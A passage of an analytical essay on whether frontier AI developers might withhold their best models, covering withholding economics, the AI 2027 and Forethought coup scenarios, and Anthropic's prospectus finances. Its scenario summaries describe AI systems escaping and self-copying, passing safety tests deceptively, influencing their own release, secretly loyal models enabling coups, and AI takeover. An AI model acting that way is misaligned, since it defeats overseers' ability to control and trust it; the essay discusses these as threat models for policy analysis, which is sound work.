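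The essay gives no data for this rule of thumb, but the general point is sound. Traders who spot the same underpriced share compete to buy it, and the price rises until little profit remains. The essay puts the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, so a developer that captured a quarter of it would earn about $50 billion a year.

With the same numbers, instead of using the model privately, the developer could sell it to a single trading firm, promise not to trade or to sell it to anyone else, and charge close to 100. It wouldn't have to hire traders or risk its own money. But it would depend heavily on one customer, which would have far more leverage than the thousands of small customers who buy access today.

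Drug discovery works differently because a company can publish a discovery and still profit from it under a patent. *The Shelf Life of Intelligence*, a personal blog post, predicts that developers and their chosen partners will use the strongest models for the most valuable discoveries, then release those models once better ones exist. A single cancer drug, Keytruda, earned $31.7 billion in 2025. But clinical trials take years, and the developer has to keep paying for its chips before it earns anything from a discovery.

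There is little evidence that developers already withhold models for these purposes. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence uses its own models to trade, and notes that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which could plausibly help it discover drugs. The purchase is weak evidence of withholding, because a company can own a biology business and still sell its best models.

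### Reasons to sell anyway

The most common reply is that sales pay for the next model. Altman described a cycle in which a better model attracts more use, and the income from that use pays to train a still better one. He said even a modest margin on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough to train very large models. OpenAI's revenue was far smaller, so this was a forecast. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that investors want to see revenue grow.

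A developer that withholds its newest model can still sell its older ones, but whether customers accept them depends on what else they can buy. Suppose the developer's newest model scores 100 on some measure of ability and its previous one scores 80. If the best competing model scores 75, the developer can withhold the new model and still offer the best one on the market. If the best competing model scores 95, withholding puts the developer 15 points behind, and many customers will leave. This is a problem for Kantrowitz's proposal, because a developer loses the most API customers by withholding when its lead is narrow.

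If all the developers withheld their models at once, they could avoid losing customers to one another, but any one of them could then win the others' customers by releasing its model. They would therefore need an agreement, and developers of open-weight models would have to join it. When Altman discussed slowing AI development to give society time to prepare, he said the difficulty was doing so without the leading companies appearing to collude. An agreement to withhold models would raise the same suspicion, especially if the companies kept using those models for profit.

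Customers also help developers improve their models. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI needed to see how people used its technology in real work to develop it further. A developer can learn a good deal from its own staff about how a model writes code, but much less about how the model handles an insurance claim. What customers reveal is worth more to a company that wants to automate the whole economy than to one that mainly wants to automate AI research.

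A developer may gain more from selling a model widely than from using it to speed up research. Using models to build successively better ones earns nothing until the developer sells something or uses a model to make money. A developer that waits gives up income now for more later, and a competitor may have caught up by then. Selling to millions of people also lets the developer earn money from uses it would never have thought of, without entering each business itself.

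Governments might also intervene. Seven of the 25 interviewees raised this possibility, and one expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself. It is unclear how much weight that prediction deserves, but a developer that expected intervention would have another reason to share its model, at least with the government.

### What Altman's statement proves

Altman has publicly opposed keeping advanced AI in a few hands. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in the July interview, as quoted by Big Technology. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." Kantrowitz read this as rejecting his suggestion that developers might stop selling their best models.

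When an interviewer asked Altman what OpenAI stands for, he warned against a small group that keeps AI to itself because it considers the technology too dangerous for anyone else. The interviewer didn't ask whether OpenAI would hold back a model for a year to speed up its research, or use one to build products while selling a weaker version. OpenAI could do either and still claim to be putting AI in everyone's hands.

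Altman seems to hold the general view consistently. In February 2026 he said that concentrating AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety, according to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports similar remarks in August. Abandoning a position he has repeated this often would somewhat damage his reputation.

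OpenAI's plans can still change quickly. In autumn 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that, within months, Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, had changed the goal to AI systems doing "a significant fraction" of research alongside people.

Altman's statement is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI will do if withholding becomes profitable. It gives customers no right to a model and doesn't limit how long OpenAI can delay a release. His remark that OpenAI plans to use much of its future computing power to serve customers is somewhat better evidence, because a business that did so would lose money by turning them away. But OpenAI could change how it uses that computing power.

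### When withholding pays

The motives and the replies fit into one comparison. Let S be the profit the developer loses by selling only its older models. Let U be what it gains by using the freed chips itself, including any profit from private use that depends on nobody else having the model. Let D be the damage it avoids by keeping the model from competitors. Withholding pays if

U + D > S

Suppose S is 40, U is 15 and D is 10. The developer gains 25 by withholding and loses 40, so it should sell. If its competitors fall behind and customers are content with its older models, S might drop to 20, and withholding would be the better choice. The same would be true if better automated research raised U to 35, even if S stayed at 40.

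Before withholding the model from everyone, the developer should check whether it would gain more by excluding only its competitors. With U at 35, D at 10 and S at 40, full withholding gives it a net gain of 5 compared with selling to everyone. Suppose that excluding only competitors would keep 36 of the 40 in sales and avoid 8 of the 10 in damage. The developer would then lose 4 and avoid 8, for a net gain of 4. Full withholding is only slightly better, and a small rise in what customers will pay would make excluding only competitors the better choice. A developer with enough chips for both its researchers and its customers has even less reason to turn ordinary customers away.

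Even when a developer would gain in the long run by withholding a model, it needs cash for chips until those gains arrive. That cash could come from selling older models, from a private use that earns money quickly, such as trading, or from a backer. A developer with a moderate research advantage and a rich parent company may therefore withhold a model sooner than one with a larger advantage and no savings.

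## Scenarios in which the outside check disappears

Whether a developer can do without outsiders depends partly on the order of events, such as whether its research succeeds before it runs out of money or loses its lead. Several groups have worked through possible sequences by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the future might go.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

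In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. Several competitors have caught up with the model OpenBrain sells, so it releases Agent-1. When they seem to be catching up again late that year, it releases a version that costs a tenth as much. Up to that point, customers' freedom to switch to competitors gets them better models but doesn't slow OpenBrain's research.

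In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research. The safety team finds that the model might be able to escape, copy itself to other servers and avoid detection if it tried. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, although it also wants to concentrate on research. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what the model can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the scenario's notes that further training is still improving the model a lot, so OpenBrain sees no particular reason to turn it into a product yet.

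The table compares the speed of OpenBrain's research with what outsiders can use. A speed of 3x means one week of work on algorithms with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it.

| Date in the scenario | Best internal model | Speed of research | Best OpenBrain model open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | Agent-1 |
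| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25x | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | Agent-3-mini |

By February 2027 OpenBrain tries to stay on good terms with the White House, because almost no one else can still stop it. It no longer considers customers when making research decisions. OpenBrain also puts less work into defences against misuse, since no customer will use Agent-3. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as external only, so the institute learns nothing about models kept in-house.

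In July other American developers release models nearly as good as the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January. They also ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports the company. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a distilled model it can serve to customers without taking many chips away from research. The model is far better than anything else on sale, and investors pour billions into startups that build on it. These deployers are doing business with OpenBrain again, but they have very little leverage because no other supplier has a comparable model.

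The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the model is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. The government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally. Customers and cloud partners have no seat on the committee. OpenBrain's employees have some power, since their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive.

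Customers still matter financially. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading developer's revenue and costs each to roughly triple every year, even as it uses a smaller share of its chips to serve customers. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in revenue and spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. If both tripled, it would take in $105 billion and spend $120 billion in 2027. OpenBrain therefore depends on its customers' money while it withholds Agent-2 and Agent-3, but it can ignore their wishes because they keep buying its weaker models.

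That is a large assumption for the first half of 2027, when OpenBrain's best public model is about a year old and its competitors are at most nine months behind its internal work. By spring, some competitors should be selling something better than Agent-1, which would give OpenBrain's customers good reason to switch. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe OpenBrain losing customers.

Cloud companies could also have more power than they use in the scenario. Dean expects the leading developer to use about 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027 but to own only about 6%, so it would rent around 70% of the chips it uses. No cloud company in the scenario threatens to withhold them. The White House instead draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's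 computing power from 20% to 50%. A government willing to do that could also override a cloud company that refused to supply OpenBrain.

### Power inside one company

Stix and colleagues describe a shorter scenario in which a company gains power without outsiders noticing. The company automates its AI research and improves its models almost entirely through better software. Because it doesn't need many more chips, there is no sudden burst of construction or electricity use for outsiders to see. The company then has a workforce of AI systems that it can copy at will and run around the clock, and can outcompete human businesses in almost any sector it enters.

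Regulators move too slowly to keep up. Unions lose their leverage because the company employs few people, and developers could train AI systems not to strike. Stix and colleagues don't discuss customers among these limits on corporate power, but in this scenario a law firm that builds a service on the company's model loses its supplier, which becomes its competitor. The firm's former clients become the company's customers, so the company still has to sell something. It also becomes visible once it enters other industries, although by then it may have a very long lead.

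From there, a government may come to rely on the company's systems for intelligence or military planning until the company holds political power that nobody deliberately gave it. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers may use an unreleased model for their own ends, perhaps starting with something harmless. An ordinary corporate conspiracy needs people to carry it out, and they can refuse or tell others. AI systems can do much of that work without leaving the usual paper trail.

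Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines that second danger more closely. It analyses risks rather than telling a dated story, and it assumes AI far more capable than today's. Access to such AI could narrow in two stages. First, rising costs, a government decision to centralise development or a burst of automated research could leave one project far ahead of the others. Then that project's chief executive or a senior official could demand exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of AI systems, each better than top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

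That person could have the systems design weapons without human engineers who might warn others, or hack into robots that an army already uses. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The second stage matters for internal-only use because it also shuts out the developer's own staff. When a company withholds a model from customers, hundreds of its employees can still see what the model does, but Forethought worries that even they may lose access.

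Selling AI to a government can create its own danger. Forethought warns that a developer could secretly make a model loyal to the developer's leaders, who could use it to stage a coup once an army had deployed it. This kind of coup depends on external deployment, so Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and write safeguards into their contracts. It also recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties. A defence ministry would then have a customer's leverage over its supplier, provided that another supplier could meet its needs.

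### The argument against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that rules that only delay release may miss the dangers of AI if those dangers come from what a developer does internally. The post describes a simplified AI takeover as a cycle. A company uses a model internally to build a stronger successor, then releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take control, it does so after release. If not, the company uses it to build the next one.

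Intervening at release is too late, even though the takeover happens afterward, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in late 2027, and company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December. The AI systems don't kill humanity until 2030, but by then blocking a product launch would achieve nothing.

The argument also applies if the AI systems obey a few people at the company. Those people gain their advantage while only they can use the model. Delaying release by six months gives them six more months of exclusive use, and their advantage grows if they spend that time building a better model. The post tentatively recommends not delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment.

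A developer might instead promise never to release a model that could take over. The post argues that this probably wouldn't work. A capable misaligned model might behave well during safety tests in order to pass them, influence the decision about its own release, or escape. Someone might also steal its weights, and competition and the model's usefulness would create pressure to release it. The first three possibilities assume that the model is already working against its developer. The worry about a small group of people doesn't need that assumption, so it is the better argument for someone who doubts that AI systems will scheme.

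The post's most specific proposal, made in a footnote, is that companies should release any model that is nearly or fully able to automate AI research before using it for that research. Patel's proposed 90-day wait is similar. Under either rule, a developer couldn't build a lead with a model that nobody else had. The developer would also have an incentive to prepare the model for customers quickly, because its own researchers would be waiting to use it.

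The post accepts that there is some force to the objection that internal use helps a developer find out whether a model is aligned, but it favors using the model first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. Many ordinary customers offer such settings, though a hospital or a bank may not. Continuous training is a harder problem. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day with data that the previous day's version produced, so there is never a finished model to release, and producing that data is already a form of AI research. A workable rule would have to specify which version the developer must release and which internal uses have to wait.

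### Objections and replies

*Biological and cyber attacks.* A developer worried only about misuse might do best to keep its public models well behind its internal ones and give defenders the better models. The post treats this as a serious option but objects that it would cost a lot in lost sales and require discipline. If the developer didn't maintain that discipline, the public would face the sudden jump in capabilities that the post warns about. This objection is weaker for biological weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

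*AI 2027* shows how much safety depends on a model's refusals once it is on sale. In its scenario, external evaluators train Agent-3-mini on published data about biological weapons, and it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. OpenBrain can still sell it safely because the model runs on OpenBrain's servers and users can't get around its safeguards. If thieves took the weights, they could remove those safeguards. The example supports selling access to such a model through an API, but not publishing its weights.

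One drawback of releasing a model is that competitors can use it to speed up their research. The post suggests that developers could limit this by blocking the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. But a block would affect the companies most able to catch up, so it would remove part of the benefit of release.

Withholding a model may also fail to keep it from the competitor its developer fears most. OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, and China steals the model's weights a month later. OpenBrain's customers, its American competitors and US allies still have no access to the model.

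*Limited release.* An example in *AI 2027* fits the post's guess that release to a few partners misses most of the benefits. In August 2027, the White House gives close allies limited access to Agent-3. Two months later, after the leak about Agent-4, foreign governments realise they have been seeing obsolete models. This is weak support for the guess, since the story and the post come from the same organisation. Partners with access to the newest model and the right to publish their findings would be in a much better position.

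*A first step towards slower development.* People who accept a delay in release now might accept a delay in research later. According to the post, this "seems very possible", and those who favour delay for this reason should say so openly. Delaying release could slow research by cutting the developer's income, or speed it up by freeing chips. The best sign that one delay leads to the other would be a developer that restricted both release and research at once. Anthropic did so in November 2026, but its pause in release was open-ended, while its wait before using new models for research was only 14 days.

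One reader of the post concluded that companies should delay development and internal deployment. According to the post, this would indeed be better than delaying release alone. The disagreement is about what to do if nobody can make companies slow down internally. In that case, someone who mainly fears secret concentrations of power would probably prefer early release, while someone who mainly fears a biological attack within the next few months would probably prefer a later one.

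### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent. *AI 2027* gives a believable account of how a company that releases models under commercial pressure could start withholding them a year later. Its numbers can also reveal assumptions that a general argument would leave unstated, such as Dean's forecast that revenue will keep tripling while customers get older or weaker models.

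A scenario can't show how likely its sequence of events is. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is improbable. If a scenario needs four independent events, each with a 60% chance, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The real chance could be higher because the events may be connected. For instance, a company with a large lead can raise money more easily. Other sequences could also lead to the same outcome.

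The three scenario works are also not independent evidence. They all appeared in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues cite the other two. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, which probably helped them find gaps in their scenario, but people who discuss the same ideas can share the same mistakes.

#### A large lead

OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 for six months because its competitors need that long to build a model close to it. If they needed only three months, they would have a comparable model on sale in April 2027, when OpenBrain's research is running at about 4x rather than the 10x it reaches in June. OpenBrain would then have to choose between releasing Agent-2 and losing customers, before it had gained much from withholding the model.

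Actual leads in computing power look small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the estimates overlap so much that DeepMind could have been first. DeepMind's estimated total was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Dean likewise expects two or three companies to have similar shares of the world's computing power in 2027. OpenBrain's lead therefore has to come mostly from better algorithms and AI researchers, which competitors can copy or steal more easily than data centres.

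#### Acceleration through software alone

In Stix and colleagues' scenario, progress stays hidden because nearly all of it comes from software. In *AI 2027*, software accounts for only about half of progress, and the other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal speed. When AI makes algorithmic research 10 times faster in June 2027, overall progress is therefore only about 5 times faster. OpenBrain's researchers also have to wait for chips to run experiments. Suppliers keep more leverage in this scenario, and a company that needs gigawatts of electricity is hard to hide, even if outsiders can't tell what its chips are doing.

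Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, research running 100 times faster would halve it every 3.65 days. *AI 2027* estimates that perhaps 5 to 10 halvings would occur before progress levelled off, so the burst would last between 18 and 37 days. A burst that short could make customers powerless even if the developer still needed their money over a full year, since few of them could switch suppliers within a month.

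#### Pace

Outsiders would have more time to act if AI progress were slower than in the scenario. The original text allowed for progress after 2026 to be up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, the six months between withholding Agent-2 and releasing Agent-3-mini would become 30 months. Customers could change suppliers in that time, and legislators could pass a law.

The authors have since moved towards slower forecasts. The story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, according to the AXRP interview. When they published, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level general AI, but their median dates were somewhat later, according to notes added to the website in 2025. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding was 2030, three years after OpenBrain has one in the story. An update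 in July 2025 pushed the median back by another year and a half, although the authors still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

On the other hand, Anthropic was already withholding Mythos from the public in spring 2026, while OpenBrain in the story withholds nothing comparable until January 2027. A company can evidently have reasons to withhold a model well before the model can run the company's research, and at that stage the company still needs its customers.

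#### Secrecy

In *AI 2027*, secrecy lasts for about nine months, from the decision to withhold Agent-2 to the leak about Agent-4, though it fails against spies much sooner. The scenario Stix and colleagues describe requires secrecy to last until the company is too powerful to stop, which is much harder if employees can still see what is happening. The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over internal-only use became public in November 2026 because people there talked to a journalist. In Forethought's account, secrecy could last longer because a chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with AI would have fewer people who could leak, but the company would first have to reach that point without a leak.

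#### No need for new money

None of the three works includes an investor who refuses to fund the developer. OpenBrain's revenue grows about as fast as its costs, and the company Stix and colleagues describe gets rich from its AI workforce. A real developer may need outside money just when it would like to stop selling. PitchBook's analyst note *OpenAI Waiting for $1 Trillion* (2026) reports OpenAI's projection that its operations will spend $63 billion more cash than they bring in during 2027. PitchBook estimates that the yearly shortfall, including the cost of building computing capacity, will reach about $110 billion in 2028.

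OpenAI made that projection assuming it would sell its models. If it withheld its best model and lost customers, it would have to raise even more money. Investors might agree if they expected automated research to make the company enormously valuable. But they would be paying for results they couldn't yet see, and they could demand a say in how the company used the model.

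## Accounts and contracts: how far developers depend on customers and cloud partners

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house while customers go on paying for older ones. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how long a real company could do that. Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, US law required it to publish a prospectus describing its revenue, main contracts and risks. It filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so the figures are more reliable than an executive's remarks on a podcast. The warnings are less informative, because lawyers have a reason to list everything that could go wrong.

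### Revenue and the largest customers

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 and rose another 47% in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The table leaves out very large paper losses that Anthropic recorded because its rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) more valuable. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

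| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.58 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Most of this money comes from customers who pay for what they use. They paid about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These customers can cut their spending from one day to the next without cancelling anything.

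Five customers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, made up roughly 25% of its revenue in the nine months to September, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). If that share held in the third quarter, the five paid an average of about $850 million each that quarter. Muppidi and Hirsch also report that many customers have no long-term contract.

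If one of them left, Anthropic would lose much less than $850 million a quarter, because it was short of computing power. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). With one large customer fewer, it could rent less of this capacity or use it to serve others. If all five left together, Anthropic would lose about $4.2 billion a quarter and have more trouble replacing it. But the five, which may well compete with one another, would first have to agree on a demand.

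Anthropic also reported that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This figure is net of customers who left or cut back, so it could hide a fair number of departures. It still suggests that the customers who stayed now rely on Claude for much more of their work, which makes them more dependent on Anthropic and more valuable to it.

### The cost of withholding a new model

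Anthropic told investors in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. This is the most direct evidence in the accounts that internal-only use would be expensive, although Anthropic didn't tell investors how expensive.

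The share of revenue that comes from new models isn't enough to answer that question, because many of the same customers would have paid for the previous models if the new ones had been withheld. Suppose 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or $13.6 billion, came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic had withheld those models and a fifth of that spending had gone to competitors, it would have lost $2.7 billion. If four-fifths had gone, it would have lost $10.9 billion.

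A high share of revenue from models released in the past six months shows that customers move to new models quickly once they can get them. They may move because the new model is much better, or because changing the model's name takes a few minutes and the price is the same. If the new model never came, many would leave only in the first case. When a developer releases a model every month or two, the share also covers several models, so withholding only the strongest would put less revenue at risk than the share suggests. If a developer stopped releasing models altogether, the share would fall to zero after six months by definition, even if no customer left.

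Better evidence comes from what happens to a developer's revenue when its models fall behind. Anthropic's third quarter is an example. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's prospectus closely for his newsletter thezvi, writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 145% in one quarter to 47% in the next. If the models were the reason, a developer that falls somewhat behind grows more slowly but doesn't lose revenue at once.

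There are other explanations for the slowdown. Mowshowitz mentions a claim that people use less AI in the summer quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing its limit. October's revenue growth does not settle the matter. Anthropic had released a much better-received model, Opus 5.5, in late September, and its annualised revenue then rose by $10 billion in a month to $81 billion, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. That is growth of 14% in a month, about the same monthly rate as growth of 47% in a quarter.

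### How long the money would last

A developer that withholds a model still has to pay for its chips. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, or about 11 years at October's rate of $81 billion a year.

About $320 billion of this total appears in the prospectus's table of contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That part equals less than five years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under arrangements with no fixed price. Some contracts can be ended early. From 2027, for example, a lease of computing power from SpaceX can be ended with 90 days' notice. About 80% of an earlier total of at least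 $518 billion either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian article that relays Reuters.

The dates of the payments matter more than their total. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due by 2045. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion, of which $95.6 billion was cash and $36.3 billion was short-term investments.

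If Anthropic then stopped selling anything, it would have $62.1 billion left after a year of contracted payments. It would still owe $377.7 billion over the following 39 months, or about $9.7 billion a month if the payments are even. The money would run out after roughly another six months, so Anthropic could last about 18 months without customers.

The share sale considerably lengthened the time Anthropic could cover its contracted payments. The company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), raising $79.4 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price. It would then have had about $237 billion, enough for 29 months of contracted payments. Eleven days after the shares were due to start trading, Amodei announced the pause in general releases. Nothing suggests that the company planned this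 timing, but the sales left it very well placed to bear the cost of the pause.

A developer that keeps one model to itself wouldn't lose all its sales. The next table starts from the same $237 billion and adds running costs other than computing. Anthropic's were about $21 billion a year in 2026, but some of those aren't paid in cash and some, such as fees to resellers, fall with sales. The table therefore assumes $10 billion a year with no sales, $15 billion if sales halve and $21 billion if sales stay level.

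| Sales after September 2026 | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|
| None | About 27 months |
| Half the third-quarter level | About 35 months |
| Level with the third quarter | About 49 months |

These rough estimates assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts, cancels none, borrows nothing and finds no more investors. Even so, they show that customers have little immediate financial leverage over the company. If Anthropic kept its best model in-house and lost half its revenue, it could pay its bills until the middle of 2029. For comparison, OpenBrain needs to cover six months in *AI 2027*.

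Customers' leverage over Anthropic grows over time, because the company signed its computing contracts expecting to grow. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, payments under the contracts average about $116 billion a year, 1.7 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its computing commitments. That would require many more customers, or several times as much spending from existing ones. A company with these contracts could delay a model for a year much more easily than it could permanently stop selling its best models.

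Investors made this possible, but they have less power now than before they paid. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had nearly all of it. Refusing to fund a developer can hurt it only when it needs more money, and Anthropic won't need more for some time. The new shareholders also can't outvote the management. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board. Shareholders can still sell, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make the next fundraising round harder.

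### Customers and researchers share the same chips

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and manages them as a single pool, allocating them wherever they are most productive. It can therefore move any capacity it hasn't promised to particular customers to its researchers, without buying new chips or asking a supplier's permission. Its computing bill, which covers both training models and running them for customers, was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

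The fall in Anthropic's computing costs from 201% to 55% of revenue looks like good evidence that customers have started to pay for research. A year earlier, revenue covered only half of those costs and investors covered the rest. By 2026, revenue covered all of them, with some left over for salaries. In that sense Anthropic depends on its customers much more than it used to, although its cash reserves give it some protection against pressure from them.

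Contracts that commit Anthropic to paying for chips whether or not customers use them also affect its choice between selling and research, in two opposite ways. If customers left, Anthropic would still owe the money, so losing sales would hurt it more than if it rented chips by the day. But it would also still have the chips, and its researchers could use them at almost no extra cost. For a developer in this position, the main effect of losing customers would be a shortage of cash some years later, and it would have a lot of spare capacity for research in the meantime.

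Anthropic is unusually open about what it wants from that research. In thezvi, Mowshowitz, a critic who thinks the company plays down the danger, summarises the prospectus's core business plan in his own words as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If his summary is right, anyone who bought the shares had fair warning that the company might favour research over sales. A shareholder who believed in the plan would have little reason to object if Anthropic withheld a model that was good at research.

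The same prospectus states that frequent releases are necessary. Both claims can be true while releases pay for the research, but they conflict once a model is so useful for research that each chip serving customers slows Anthropic down. The accounts don't show how close the company is to that point.

Anthropic warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. In a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety, according to a company blog post cited by The Indian Express. Customers' payments help fund that 6%, but no customer seems to have made it a condition of buying.

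These calculations all use 2026 costs and prices. If AI systems came to do most of the research, the developer might spend much less on staff and much more on chips, and a far better model could bring in sums that no existing customer would consider paying. But the developer would still owe the cloud companies what it had promised them.

### Cloud companies as resellers

Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents for each dollar of these sales, according to Business Standard. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that the share, now including sales through Microsoft, was 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

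The resellers have less power over Anthropic than their 48% share of its revenue suggests. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, some of its customers would buy directly from Anthropic, which would no longer pay a fee on those sales. The fee is 16 cents per dollar, so Anthropic would break even on losing a reseller if 84% of the spending moved to direct sales, leaving aside the cost of serving those customers. If all three resellers left and only 60% moved, Anthropic would lose 24 cents of each dollar they had brought in, a serious loss equal to about 12% of its total revenue.

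The fees may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its sales through the three cloud companies were about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so if they received the whole increase, their fees were more than a third of what their customers paid. They probably received less, since other partners were also paid fees. If the fee were 35%, Anthropic would break even with only 65% of the spending moving to direct sales. Charging a higher fee earns a reseller more but weakens its leverage, because the developer would lose less if the reseller left.

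Resellers have other ways to put pressure on Anthropic. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they can see its prices and terms, and that they could favour their own AI models. Amazon could list its own model above Claude, or offer customers a discount for choosing it, without cancelling any contract. This kind of pressure affects Claude's sales, but it gives Amazon no obvious leverage over a model that Anthropic has never put on sale.

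### Cloud companies as suppliers and shareholders

The same companies also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic must, whether or not it uses the capacity, spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. These commitments make up about 30% of the $895.4 billion. The rest includes deals with smaller companies, such as Nscale and Lambda, that rent out Nvidia chips.

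Anthropic has become less dependent on any one supplier by spreading its contracts, but it can't replace a large one quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 it was already paying well above its usual price for short-term capacity, and if a supplier had held back a tenth of its chips, Anthropic would have had to find more in the same tight market. Anthropic warned that its reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute".

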